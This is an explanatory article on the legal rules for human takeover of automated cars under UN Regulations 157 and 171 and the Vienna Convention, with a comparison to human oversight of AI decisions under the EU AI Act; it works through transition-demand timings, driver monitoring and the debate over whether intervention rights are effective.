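# Legal requirements for driver takeover and human intervention in automated systems

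## What are rules on takeover and human intervention meant to secure?

Several bodies of law allow a machine to drive a car, or to recommend a decision about somebody's life, on condition that a person can take over, correct the machine or stop it. They include United Nations regulations on automated vehicles, the road traffic laws of Germany and Britain, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Some of the rules specify how many seconds a person has to take over, while others require little more than a stop button. All of them are based on the expectation that a person will be able to put things right when the machine reaches the limit of what it can do.

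A driver on a German motorway might be reading the news on the central screen while the car steers and brakes by itself at 95 km/h, behind a lorry in the right-hand lane. When the lane markings stop at roadworks ahead, the screen goes dark, a warning sounds, and the driver has a few seconds to work out what is happening and start driving. A caseworker in a benefits office who is allowed to override an AI system's recommendation to refuse an application gets no such warning if the recommendation is wrong.

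Cars of this sort have been on sale in Germany. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked at up to 95 km/h behind another vehicle in the right-hand lane, and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 at up to 60 km/h. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), both companies announced early in 2026 that they were dropping these systems, which were expensive and had few buyers. The law that permits them is still in force, and newer law builds on it.

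### Who watches and who must be ready

The car has taken over the dynamic driving task from the driver. This task includes steering, braking, accelerating and reacting to traffic, but not choosing the destination. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeover law, and they differ in who has to watch the road and who has to be ready to drive.

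At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the whole time and be ready to step in at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over when the car detects that it is reaching a limit and gives notice, usually a few seconds ahead. At Level 4 nobody on board has to watch or be ready, because the system can always bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside.

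The automation level describes the human's job and is a poor guide to how capable the car is. Mercedes' newer Drive Assist Pro can drive through city traffic from starting point to destination, which Drive Pilot never could. But it is still a Level 2 system, as DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Its driver has to supervise it with hands on the wheel and may not read the news.

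The reader on the motorway is using a Level 3 system and is the fallback user, the person who must be ready to drive when the system signals. Most of the other terms come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic in the same carriageway. The warning in the scene is a transition demand, the system's signal that the human must take back the driving. The car keeps driving while the demand lasts, a period called the transition phase. A demand may follow from an event known in advance, such as the motorway exit, or from an unplanned one. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include road construction, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck.

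If the driver does not respond, or if the car suffers a severe failure, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic procedure that normally ends in a stop. The minimal risk condition is the stopped or otherwise safer state that the manoeuvre leads to. Regulation 157 sets the timing of these steps in seconds.

The caseworker's role is usually called human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines this as one or more people supervising a system, usually with the power to change how it runs or what results from it. A Level 2 driver fits this definition well, but a Level 3 driver fits it badly because someone who is allowed to look away is hardly supervising. A Level 3 driver is more like a backup whom the system has to alert, whereas the caseworker has to notice unprompted that something is wrong.

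### Rules for vehicles, for drivers and for AI products

The power to intervene usually depends on more than one kind of law. On the technical side, a manufacturer needs type approval before selling a car. This is an authority's certificate that the type of vehicle meets the technical rules. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries adopt common vehicle regulations and recognise each other's approvals. The manufacturer submits documents and a sample vehicle, a technical service tests the vehicle, and one country's authority grants the approval. Every car of that type then carries a mark with the letter E and that country's number. Governments negotiate the regulations in a UN working party called WP.29, which is open to any UN member (European Commission, 2025). This process produced Regulation 157 and a broader regulation in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the broader regulation requires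 automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

Type approval sets requirements for the vehicle, so Regulation 157 can make the manufacturer build a screen that switches off when the transition demand begins, but it cannot make the driver put down a book. Each country sets drivers' duties in its own rules of conduct, which the regulation expressly does not affect. German law, for example, lets the driver of an approved Level 3 car turn away from the traffic but requires them to resume control without delay when the system prompts them to.

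Britain recognises approvals under the 1958 agreement, but it also keeps a separate list of vehicles that count as driving themselves for insurance purposes. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the test is whether the car can operate in a mode in which no individual controls it or needs to monitor it. Before listing a car, the agency looks for evidence that, among other things, it can comply with British traffic rules.

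Product rules for AI apply to the caseworker. The EU AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them professionally. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

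Vehicle rules set the warning time, while rules of conduct govern what the driver may be doing when the warning comes. The drawback of this division is that a warning long enough for a driver looking out of the window may be too short for one with a laptop on their knees.

### Why the Vienna Convention had to change

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, requires its parties to keep their traffic rules in line with its own. They therefore had to address it before they could let drivers read at the wheel. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must "at all times be able to control his vehicle", and Article 8(6) requires drivers to minimise any activity other than driving. Article 13 adds that drivers must have their vehicle under control in all circumstances and be able to perform every manoeuvre required of them.

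A driver absorbed in the news breaks the last of these rules and probably the others. This problem was clear well before Level 3 cars reached the market. *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (Pesut, 2014), a presentation by an official of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, set out the options then under discussion. Governments could change nothing, refer to the technical vehicle regulations, or write a definition of driver assistance into the treaty. They had not agreed, though a compromise was emerging.

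The compromise became Article 8(5bis), which took effect on 23 March 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic*. Under this article, a system that influences the way a vehicle is driven counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The second condition requires that the driver have the power to intervene, but not that the driver be in a fit state to use it.

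Article 8(5bis) left in place the requirement that a moving vehicle have a driver. In 2020 eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed Article 34bis, under which a vehicle is "deemed" to meet that requirement while an automated system is driving it, provided that the system complies with the technical regulations and with domestic law on operation. The explanatory notes in UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) present this wording as a way of respecting the substance of the convention. The provision has effect only within the country whose rules apply, so no country has to accept driverless cars because its neighbour does. The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*.

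How much the amendment changed is debatable. The British government thought the treaty had always been flexible enough, and called the amendment "merely clarificatory" in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021). That may be right about what countries could already do. But Article 34bis does not mention a person who can take over, so the technical regulations and each country's own law now determine whether anyone has to be ready to do so, and in what condition.

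In September 2022 the UN's road safety forum adopted a resolution on when drivers may do other things, such as reading, while the system drives. It covers issuing transition demands early enough and monitoring the driver's availability, according to *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*, a report by CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association.

### What it takes to intervene effectively

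A person can have the right to take over from an automated system but be unable to use it, for example because they are asleep. Sterz and colleagues offer a usable standard for judging when such a right is effective. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly to reduce risk, and they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They wrote with AI systems in mind but consider the definition broad enough for other roles, and it applies fairly well to someone reading in an automated car on the motorway.

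A person has causal power if their actions make a relevant difference. A driver has it if turning the wheel changes where the car goes. Regulation 157 provides this through the system override, a driver's input that takes priority over the automated steering or speed control. Sterz and colleagues rule out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an overseer's actions that the workplace ignores by default. If a manager routinely reversed a caseworker's overrides, the caseworker would have a pseudo-option.

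The driver also needs epistemic access, which means enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to see the risk and know how to avert it. A driver who looks up from a screen has to find out that the lane is closing, which side is free and whether anything is coming up from behind, and the warning provides very little of this information.

Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. A driver who is asleep or drunk lacks it. A reflex is enough, as in the paper's example of a worker who slams the stop button an instant before a factory robot injures a colleague. But boredom can destroy self-control. If watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, the oversight fails through no particular fault of the person. Level 3 law allows drivers' minds to wander and relies on the transition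 demand to bring their attention back.

Finally, the person must want to avert the risk. A driver who hears and understands the warning but chooses to keep reading meets the other three conditions but lacks a fitting intention. In an office, overseers who have to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and research into job design, discusses the same four conditions and suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

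Time affects at least two of these conditions, though it is not itself one of them. At 95 km/h a car covers about 26 metres every second. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds may be too little for a person to understand a warning, in which case they lack epistemic access. In the extreme case, the chance to act passes before the person can press the button, so they lose causal power as well. Takeover time, which runs from the transition demand to the driver's first effective input, can therefore overstate the driver's readiness. Drivers may take the wheel before they understand the traffic around them, and they need longer to drive well again.

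The four conditions leave a good deal open. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and the paper does not settle how much of it is enough in a given setting, so nobody can read a minimum number of seconds off the definition. That has to come from experiments. The definition does have one sharp consequence. Its authors argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens. A driver who never had time to understand the situation would then not be morally responsible for the crash, even where the law says that this driver should have taken over. (The authors warn against treating their account as a model for legal responsibility.)

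### A safeguard or a formality?

Those who regard a legal power to intervene as a real safeguard can point to cases in which human operators caught automated systems' errors. People may also be better than machines at judging unusual cases and at weighing social norms that nobody has programmed. On certain tasks, joint decisions were more accurate when the machine proposed a set of answers that very probably contained the right one and a human chose only if the set held more than one. Another argument is that if the law did not require an override and a warning, some manufacturers would leave them out, and then even an alert driver could do nothing.

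The opposite view is that the power to intervene is a formality whenever the person cannot use it. Ben Green, the critic Sterz and colleagues cite most, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. He and others find little evidence that people reliably improve on the systems they oversee. People trust a reliable machine too much and stop checking it, which is called automation bias, or they trust it too little and overrule it when it is right. Organisations also often buy such systems because human judgement was not good enough, then appoint the same humans to supervise them. At worst, the overseer makes a system that should not be in use look legitimate.

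The objection is weaker for automated driving on motorways than for automated decisions about benefits. If a driver who is reading never looks up, the car must still bring itself to a stop. Stopping in moving traffic has its own dangers, but it does not depend on the driver. A refusal of benefits, however, may be sent out unchecked if the caseworker does not review it.

Few supporters of these rules think a control protects anyone if people cannot reach it, and critics do not want to remove the means of stopping a car. The two sides disagree about who must prove whether people can intervene effectively. A legislator can assume that people will be able to use the powers the law gives them until accidents show otherwise. Green argues that the law should not rely on human oversight until there is evidence that people can provide it.

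## What does UN Regulation 157 require, second by second?

Regulation 157 was the first binding international rule for Level 3 driving. It sets several of its requirements in seconds, metres and rates of braking, so readers can work out fairly exactly what the car does, and how far it travels, while a driver on the motorway is still turning their attention back to the road.

WP.29 adopted the regulation in June 2020. It took effect on 22 January 2021 in every country of the 1958 agreement that had not objected, and the United Nations treaty record now lists 57 parties. They include the European Union, Britain, Japan and Russia, but not the United States or China.

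### From 60 to 130 km/h

The first version applied to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway usually means in a traffic jam. In September 2020, before the regulation had taken effect, Germany was proposing to raise the limit to 130 km/h. Eleven delegations were "rather supportive", according to the meeting record reproduced on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Switzerland, which was revising its traffic rules on the basis of the 60 km/h limit, called the increase counterproductive.

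Germany got its higher limit with the 01 series of amendments, a major revision in force since 4 January 2023, according to the amendment history at GlobalAutoRegs. The revision also allows the car to change lanes by itself. The two changes are linked because paragraph 5.2.3.1 allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes on its way to a stopping place. A slower system may stop in its current lane.

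Governments have amended the text several times since then but have not changed the timing of a transition demand. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the four supplements adopted up to June 2025, which deal with matters such as magnetic interference and the recording of abandoned lane changes. The fourth also limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of a vehicle approaching from behind.

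A fifth supplement, which went to the vote in June 2026, excludes a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if an authority has already approved it under the new, broader regulation on automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists no other proposal on Regulation 157 for that month. Two more changes, on manufacturers' safety management and consultation between national authorities, go to the vote in March 2027, according to the September 2026 meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). The timings in the 2023 text therefore still apply to cars approved under Regulation 157.

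### What sets off a transition demand

Under paragraph 5.4.1 of the United Nations text, the system must recognise every situation in which it has to hand control back to the driver, and when applying for approval, the manufacturer must declare the types of situation involved. Paragraph 5.4.2 requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving, but doesn't specify how long. The rules that follow depend on how much notice the car has of the situation.

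For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. This is the most protective of the rules because it does not rely on the driver's response.

For an unplanned event, such as the roadworks where the lane markings stop, the system must issue the demand "upon detection". The regulation sets no minimum distance or time before the event, because the system cannot warn of an event before detecting it. The system must also issue the demand immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

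The car also issues a demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, if it can no longer confirm that the driver is available, or if the driver presses a pedal or operates the indicator firmly enough to rule out an accidental touch. It normally issues one after a collision too.

A system with a top speed of 95 km/h, like the one in the reader's car, must be able to recognise objects at least 82.5 m ahead. If it detected the missing lane markings at that distance, it would reach them in about three seconds, but the transition phase can last ten seconds or more. In an unplanned event, the car must therefore be able to drive some way into the conditions that made it request a driver. Paragraph 5.1.1 requires this in general terms, since an activated system has to "manage all situations including failures".

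### The first ten seconds

When the demand starts, the car must show a visible signal and add a sound, a signal the driver can feel, or both. The visible signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. The on-board screen goes dark, and a status light at the edge of the driver's view changes, for example in colour.

The car keeps steering and controlling its speed throughout. It must also operate whatever the driver will need to take over, such as the headlights, wipers and demister. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because something is blocking the road. However, a warning jerk of the brakes may bring the car to a stop if it is already moving at less than 20 km/h. If the car does stop, its hazard lights must come on within five seconds. The car should not begin an ordinary lane change if a takeover demand is already known to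 be coming partway through.

No later than four seconds after it starts, the demand must become more insistent and stay that way until it ends. From then on, it must include a haptic warning, which the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. This warning can be continuous or come in pulses. A driver wearing headphones might miss a warning sound but should still feel the haptic one.

The transition demand ends only when the driver switches the system off by one of the permitted methods or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. Under paragraph 5.4.4.1, the manoeuvre may begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand starts, except after a severe failure.

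The ten seconds are the minimum time the system must wait before it starts to stop the car because no driver has taken over. People often mistake this for the time a driver needs or is allowed, but a driver may take over after two seconds, or after twelve, when the car is already slowing. The manufacturer may also make the car wait longer, since for unplanned events the regulation sets no latest moment for the stopping manoeuvre to begin. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 does not establish that people can drive safely after ten seconds.

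### If nobody takes over

When the minimum risk manoeuvre starts, the hazard lights come on and the signal to the driver changes again, for example to a steering wheel flashing red. Braking is meant to stay within 4 m/s², a limit at which the car loses just over 14 km/h every second. This is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The system may brake harder very briefly to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

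The car has to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system that can change lanes may move to the hard shoulder, but normally not within the first three seconds of the manoeuvre. It switches from the hazard lights to the indicator while it moves across. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking. A system that cannot change lanes stops in its lane, and if it cannot detect any lane markings, it follows what the regulation calls an appropriate trajectory.

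The driver can still take over at any point in the manoeuvre. If the driver does not, the manoeuvre ends with the car stopped, the system off and the hazard lights on. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the engine has been restarted. The restart rule makes it harder to use the automatic stop as a convenience, because someone who sleeps through a demand to take over must then drive manually or restart the car.

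The ten-second wait does not apply to severe failures. These include loss of power, brake failure, sudden loss of tyre pressure, and very improbable faults in the automated system itself, such as the breakdown of an essential control unit. The loss of a single sensor does not count unless something else is also affecting safe operation. After a severe failure the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet the other requirements, but the system must still "aim at enabling a safe transition" to the driver. The driver may therefore get the least notice when the car is in its worst condition, but a technical rule could probably not avoid this, since a car that has lost power cannot be relied on to keep driving for another ten seconds.

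### How far the car travels

The distance from the start of the demand to a standstill has two parts. The car first covers its speed multiplied by the waiting time, and then needs its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate, to stop:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 130 km/h, v is 36.1 metres per second, so the car covers 361 m during a wait t of 10 seconds before it begins to brake. Braking at a = 4 m/s² takes another 163 m and about nine seconds. The car stops roughly 524 m and 19 seconds after the first signal.

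The table adds the same calculation for 60 and 95 km/h, the top speeds of the BMW and Mercedes systems. The last two columns show the forward detection range that the regulation requires of a system with that top speed, and how long the car takes to cover it without braking. The 95 km/h range is interpolated between the regulation's values for 90 and 100 km/h. The totals come from unrounded figures.

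| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Total time | Required detection range | Time to cover that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14.2 s | 46 m | 2.8 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 16.6 s | 82.5 m | 3.1 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19.0 s | 150 m | 4.2 s |

These figures show what the rule on planned events means in practice. If a car holds 130 km/h for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the deceleration it is meant not to exceed, the demand for a motorway exit has to come at least 524 m before the point where automated driving must end. The distance would be shorter if the car slowed down during the ten seconds, and longer if it waited more than ten seconds before braking or braked more gently.

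Raising the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h slightly more than doubles the speed, but the braking distance grows almost fivefold because it rises with the square of the speed.

### Hazards that arrive before the driver

The sensors of a car with a top speed of 130 km/h must be able to recognise a target 150 m ahead. If the target were a broken-down van in the lane, the car would reach it at that speed in 4.2 seconds, just after the haptic warning becomes compulsory. A driver who had missed the first signals could feel the warning and hit the van almost at once. A transition demand is useless against a hazard like this, and the regulation does not rely on one. Paragraph 5.2.4 requires the system itself to stop the car behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates.

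Even the automated system has little room to stop. The regulation bases its table of detection ranges on braking at 5 m/s². At that rate a car needs 130 m to stop from 130 km/h, which leaves about 20 m, or half a second, between detecting the van and braking. At the 4 m/s² of the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car would need 163 m and would hit the van. On a slippery road the car may not be able to brake even at 5 m/s², and the system then has to lower its maximum speed to suit the available braking and visibility.

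If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the situation counts as an imminent collision risk and the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, up to full braking power, or steers around the obstacle. It may cross a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the danger, and only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking. The car must give the driver a visual signal, but a sound is optional. Once the danger has passed, the system continues driving and does not hand over control merely because it had to brake hard.

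The machine has even less time when another vehicle cuts in. The regulation lays down when the system has to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that keeps its speed as it moves across. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision must be greater than

v_rel ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² just removes the difference in speed, and the 0.35 seconds leave the system a moment to react. Take a car at 130 km/h and a lorry that pulls out in front of it at 80 km/h. The difference is 13.9 metres per second, so the system must prevent a crash as long as the time to collision is more than about 1.5 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 21 m. Someone reading the news could not contribute anything in that time.

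When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into clear view at walking pace. At higher speeds it needs only to have strategies that make a collision less likely. Paragraph 5.2.5.4 recognises that the system might not avoid every collision in conditions other than those the regulation describes, but forbids it to deactivate in such conditions. Without this prohibition, a manufacturer could design a system that switched itself off a second before an unavoidable crash, so that a human was formally driving at the moment of impact.

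### How the driver regains control

A driver can take over by pressing the same control that switched the system on. This control must always be visible and must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver has hold of the steering when the system switches off, for instance because the control is on the steering wheel.

The driver can also intervene with the ordinary driving controls. An override alone leaves the system active, while deactivation ends automated driving. A driver who is holding the wheel both overrides and deactivates the system by braking, accelerating, or steering with enough force.

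A driver who brakes without holding the steering wheel can slow the car harder than the system is already doing, but the system stays on, continues to steer and issues a transition demand. This seems sensible, since switching off would leave nobody steering. The accelerator has less priority than the brake. Pressing it *may* override the system's speed control, but it must not cause the system to break the regulation's other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance.

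The force needed to take over by turning the steering wheel must be high enough to prevent accidental takeovers, for example by a knee. It must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, and is presumably lower for a driver who is looking at the road.

Once a transition demand or a minimum risk manoeuvre is under way, paragraph 6.2.5.2 adds an easier way to take over. The driver need not turn the wheel or press a pedal, and can simply take hold of the wheel in response to the signal. But the system switches off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive, which it judges from the eyes or the head. A driver who grips the wheel while still staring at a phone has therefore not taken over, and the car keeps driving. (Read alone, this paragraph seems to exclude the button during a demand. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 makes clear that pressing it still counts as a response.)

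The regulation screens out weak or absent-minded responses, but it does not check attentiveness for every way of taking over. A driver who is looking elsewhere can still take over by turning the wheel with enough force, or by braking hard enough while holding the wheel.

After the system deactivates, the driver does all the driving. The car must not switch to a Level 2 mode that keeps steering or holding its speed, presumably because a driver could easily mistake it for the mode that just ended. The car may gradually reduce some steering support so that the driver can get used to steering again. Safety systems such as automatic emergency braking stay on.

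### When the car may refuse

The numbered paragraphs of UN Regulation 157 contain exceptions to the driver's ability to override the system, although the introduction says there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". Early press reports repeated the introduction's claim. ITS International's *UN regs safe Level 3 lane keeping agreed*, for example, said that the driver can override such systems.

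Under paragraph 6.3.6, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. During an emergency manoeuvre, paragraph 6.2.5.3 allows the system to delay deactivation until the risk has gone. After a severe failure, the manufacturer may apply different rules to both overriding and deactivation, but it must declare them and the technical service assesses them. All three exceptions are optional, so two approved cars could respond differently to the same steering input.

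There is a good case for the first exception. If a warning startles the driver into wrenching the wheel left, toward a passing car, it would be strange to let the crash happen out of respect for human control. The exception is also fairly narrow, because it covers only an input that causes the danger, not every input the software would rate as poor driving.

But it does mean that the system's assessment of the danger can override the driver's. Suppose the driver swerves to avoid a piece of metal on the road that the sensors have missed, and the sensors wrongly report a vehicle in the next lane. The system may then cancel the one action that would have helped. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and it may well be rarer than panic steering. In such a case, the driver knows about the risk, wants to avert it and acts in time, but lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. The car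 must at least record that it suppressed the input.

None of this breaches the Vienna Convention. A car approved under Regulation 157 meets the international vehicle regulations, which is enough under Article 8(5bis), so the treaty does not require the override to work in every case. The promise in the introduction describes the normal case, and the exceptions apply in the few seconds when a crash is close or something has broken.

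### Which risks fall to whom

While the system is on, it must handle nearly every immediate risk. It has to respond to a van in its lane or a lorry pulling out, even while a transition demand is pending. On paper, the regulation also provides for a driver who sleeps through every signal. Neither the system nor the driver can do much about some risks, such as a vehicle that cuts in too close for braking to help.

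The driver takes on the risk of the handover and everything after it, and the regulation gives much less protection here. The car can check that the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but not that the driver understands what is happening there. If the driver grabs the wheel and looks up two seconds after the first signal, at 95 km/h, the car has already travelled 53 m. The system confirms that the driver is attentive and switches off, though the driver may not yet know which lane is closing. The driver has then given up at least eight more seconds of automated driving and the automatic stop that would have followed.

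The warnings make this outcome more likely. The regulation gives drivers ten seconds during which the car keeps driving itself, but it also requires a visual instruction to take the wheel and a more insistent alarm within four seconds. A driver who prudently spent six or seven seconds studying the traffic before touching anything would have to do so as the alarm intensified. A quieter signal might leave more drivers reading and more cars stopped on motorways. Still, the drivers most at risk under these rules may be those who respond to the warnings too quickly. Automatic emergency braking stays on after the handover, but it responds to imminent collisions and does not help a driver who has steered into the lane that ends.

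## How does the vehicle decide that the driver is ready?

Ten seconds' notice is not enough for a driver who is asleep or has climbed into the back, so UN Regulation 157 requires the car to monitor the driver for as long as it drives itself. Under paragraph 6.1, the car must detect whether the driver is in the driving position, has the seat belt fastened and is available to take over.

Before the system will switch on, the car has to confirm that the driver is in the seat, has the belt on and is available. The first two are easy to measure. Availability is harder, because a sleeping driver can sit in the right place with the belt on. A driver may be out of the seat for one second before a transition demand begins, presumably to allow for people who lift themselves up to reach a back pocket.

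### Two signs in thirty seconds

Under paragraph 6.1.3.1, the driver counts as unavailable unless at least two criteria have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movement, and use of a control that only the driver can operate. Manufacturers choose the criteria and must justify their number and combination with documented evidence, which the technical service assesses. They may shorten the 30-second interval but not extend it.

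If a blocked camera leaves the system able to monitor fewer than two criteria, it must warn the driver immediately, even if the driver is wide awake. The system may also treat the driver as unavailable at any time, without waiting for the 30 seconds to pass.

A driver reading the news on the motorway easily passes this test, since readers blink and shift in their seats. A sleeping driver should fail it, but it is difficult for the software to tell whether a movement is "conscious", because a sleeper's head also moves when it drops forward or the car rounds a bend.

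### From the last signs to the automatic stop

Once the driver counts as unavailable, the car gives a distinctive warning, which need not be a sound. The warning continues until the driver reacts appropriately or a transition demand begins, which must happen within 15 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre ten seconds later. The table shows what happens when a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, in a car that uses the longest intervals allowed, holds its speed and then brakes at 4 m/s².

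| Time since the last two signs | What happens | Distance at 95 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Driver counts as unavailable, warning starts | 792 m | 1,083 m |
| 45 s | Transition demand starts | 1,188 m | 1,625 m |
| 55 s | Minimum risk manoeuvre may start | 1,451 m | 1,986 m |
| 62 s or 64 s | Car comes to a stop | 1,538 m | 2,149 m |

So a car at 130 km/h can travel nearly 2 km between the last sign that the driver is available and the earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre. Because the 30 and 15 seconds are upper limits and the ten seconds are a lower limit, the regulation caps the time before the transition demand at 45 seconds but sets no maximum for the total.

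Many real cases would be shorter than 30 seconds, because the full time passes only if both criteria last confirmed availability at the same moment. If the system uses just two criteria, and the driver last made a deliberate head movement 20 seconds before dozing off, that movement stops counting ten seconds after the driver falls asleep.

The car is still driving itself during those 2 km and must still brake for a stationary van. The danger arises when the driver has to take over. If the lane markings end 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, the system immediately issues a transition demand to someone it still counts as available.

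### Available and attentive

A driver is available if they can respond to a signal, and attentive if they are looking at something relevant to driving. Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, any one of three criteria is enough to confirm attentiveness: the driver's eyes are primarily on the road ahead, their eyes are on the rear-view mirrors, or their head is primarily turned towards the driving task. Manufacturers may use other criteria that are equally safe.

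Throughout the automated drive, the system monitors whether the driver is available. The driver's attentiveness matters mainly when they turn the wheel or take hold of it in response to a signal.

Level 3 driving permits a driver to be available but not attentive, for example while reading the news. A driver who is daydreaming but facing the windscreen counts as both available and attentive.

The regulation does not set a minimum time that the driver must look at the road. The manufacturer declares how its system confirms attentiveness, and the technical service assesses the evidence. The criterion for looking at the road includes the word "primarily", which suggests more than a brief glance, but the criterion for mirrors does not. A driver who has looked in the mirrors but not yet at the lane ahead can therefore count as attentive.

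### Why the screen goes dark and the phone does not

Paragraph 6.1.4 requires the on-board screen to go dark when the system issues a transition demand or switches off without one. The rule covers only activities other than driving, and the regulation's introduction lists it among the measures against misunderstanding and misuse. Darkening the screen removes a distraction, spares the driver from deciding whether to finish reading, and provides a signal exactly where the driver is looking.

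The rule covers only on-board displays, so it does not apply to a hand-held phone, a laptop or a book. If the driver is showing a film from a phone on the car's screen, the film must disappear from the screen but can keep playing on the phone. Each country's traffic law determines whether drivers may hold a phone at all.

Availability monitoring does not close this gap, because someone scrolling through messages still makes the blinks and small movements that the system checks for. Even the on-board screen may stay on during the 15-second warning to an unavailable driver, since the system does not have to suspend it until the transition demand.

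### When the driver must keep watching

UN Regulation 171 has covered Level 2 cars, whose equipment it calls driver control assistance systems, since September 2024. It requires the car to check that the driver has kept watching the road, whereas under Regulation 157 the car checks that it can call the driver back. The time limits are also much shorter under Regulation 171.

The current version is the 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It permits hands-free driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) gives the deadline for each warning. The times below are measured from when the driver looks away.

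| Step | Normal use above 10 km/h | Hands-free at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 s | 6.5 s |
| Instruction to take over at least the steering | 13 s | 11.5 s |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 16.5 s |

In normal use, the car must also ask the driver to put their hands back on the wheel once they have been off it for more than five seconds. It may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. If the driver does not respond, the car makes a stronger request within ten seconds.

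In hands-free driving, the car no longer routinely asks drivers to put their hands on the wheel, but it is stricter about where they look. At up to 60 km/h, they can look away from the road for 5 seconds before the car first asks them to look back. This limit falls linearly with speed, to 4.25 seconds at 95 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The car still travels further before the first request at higher speeds, covering 83 m at 60 km/h, 112 m at 95 km/h and 126 m at 130 km/h. When the car detects that it is approaching a system limit that requires hands on the wheel, it must ask for them at least five seconds ahead.

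A glance counts as a return to the road only if it lasts at least 200 milliseconds, and looking at the dashboard does not count. If the driver looks up after a request and then looks away again for a second or more within the next two seconds, the vehicle immediately issues another request.

The car must also block the system for at least 30 minutes of driving time if the driver is persistently inattentive. The block applies after the car has begun an automatic stop, after two instructions to take over because of prolonged inattention, or after three stronger requests within half an hour. Paragraph 6.1 of Regulation 157 contains no such count, so a Level 3 driver who repeatedly dozes off and wakes at the warning can keep using the system.

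At 130 km/h, a hands-free Level 2 car must begin to stop within about 600 m of the driver looking away, while the Level 3 car in the earlier calculation could continue for nearly 2 km. The difference is reasonable as long as the Level 3 car can deal with whatever happens over that distance. A Level 2 car may fail to recognise a hazard, and then the only safeguard is the driver watching the road.

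### The dispute over hands-free driving

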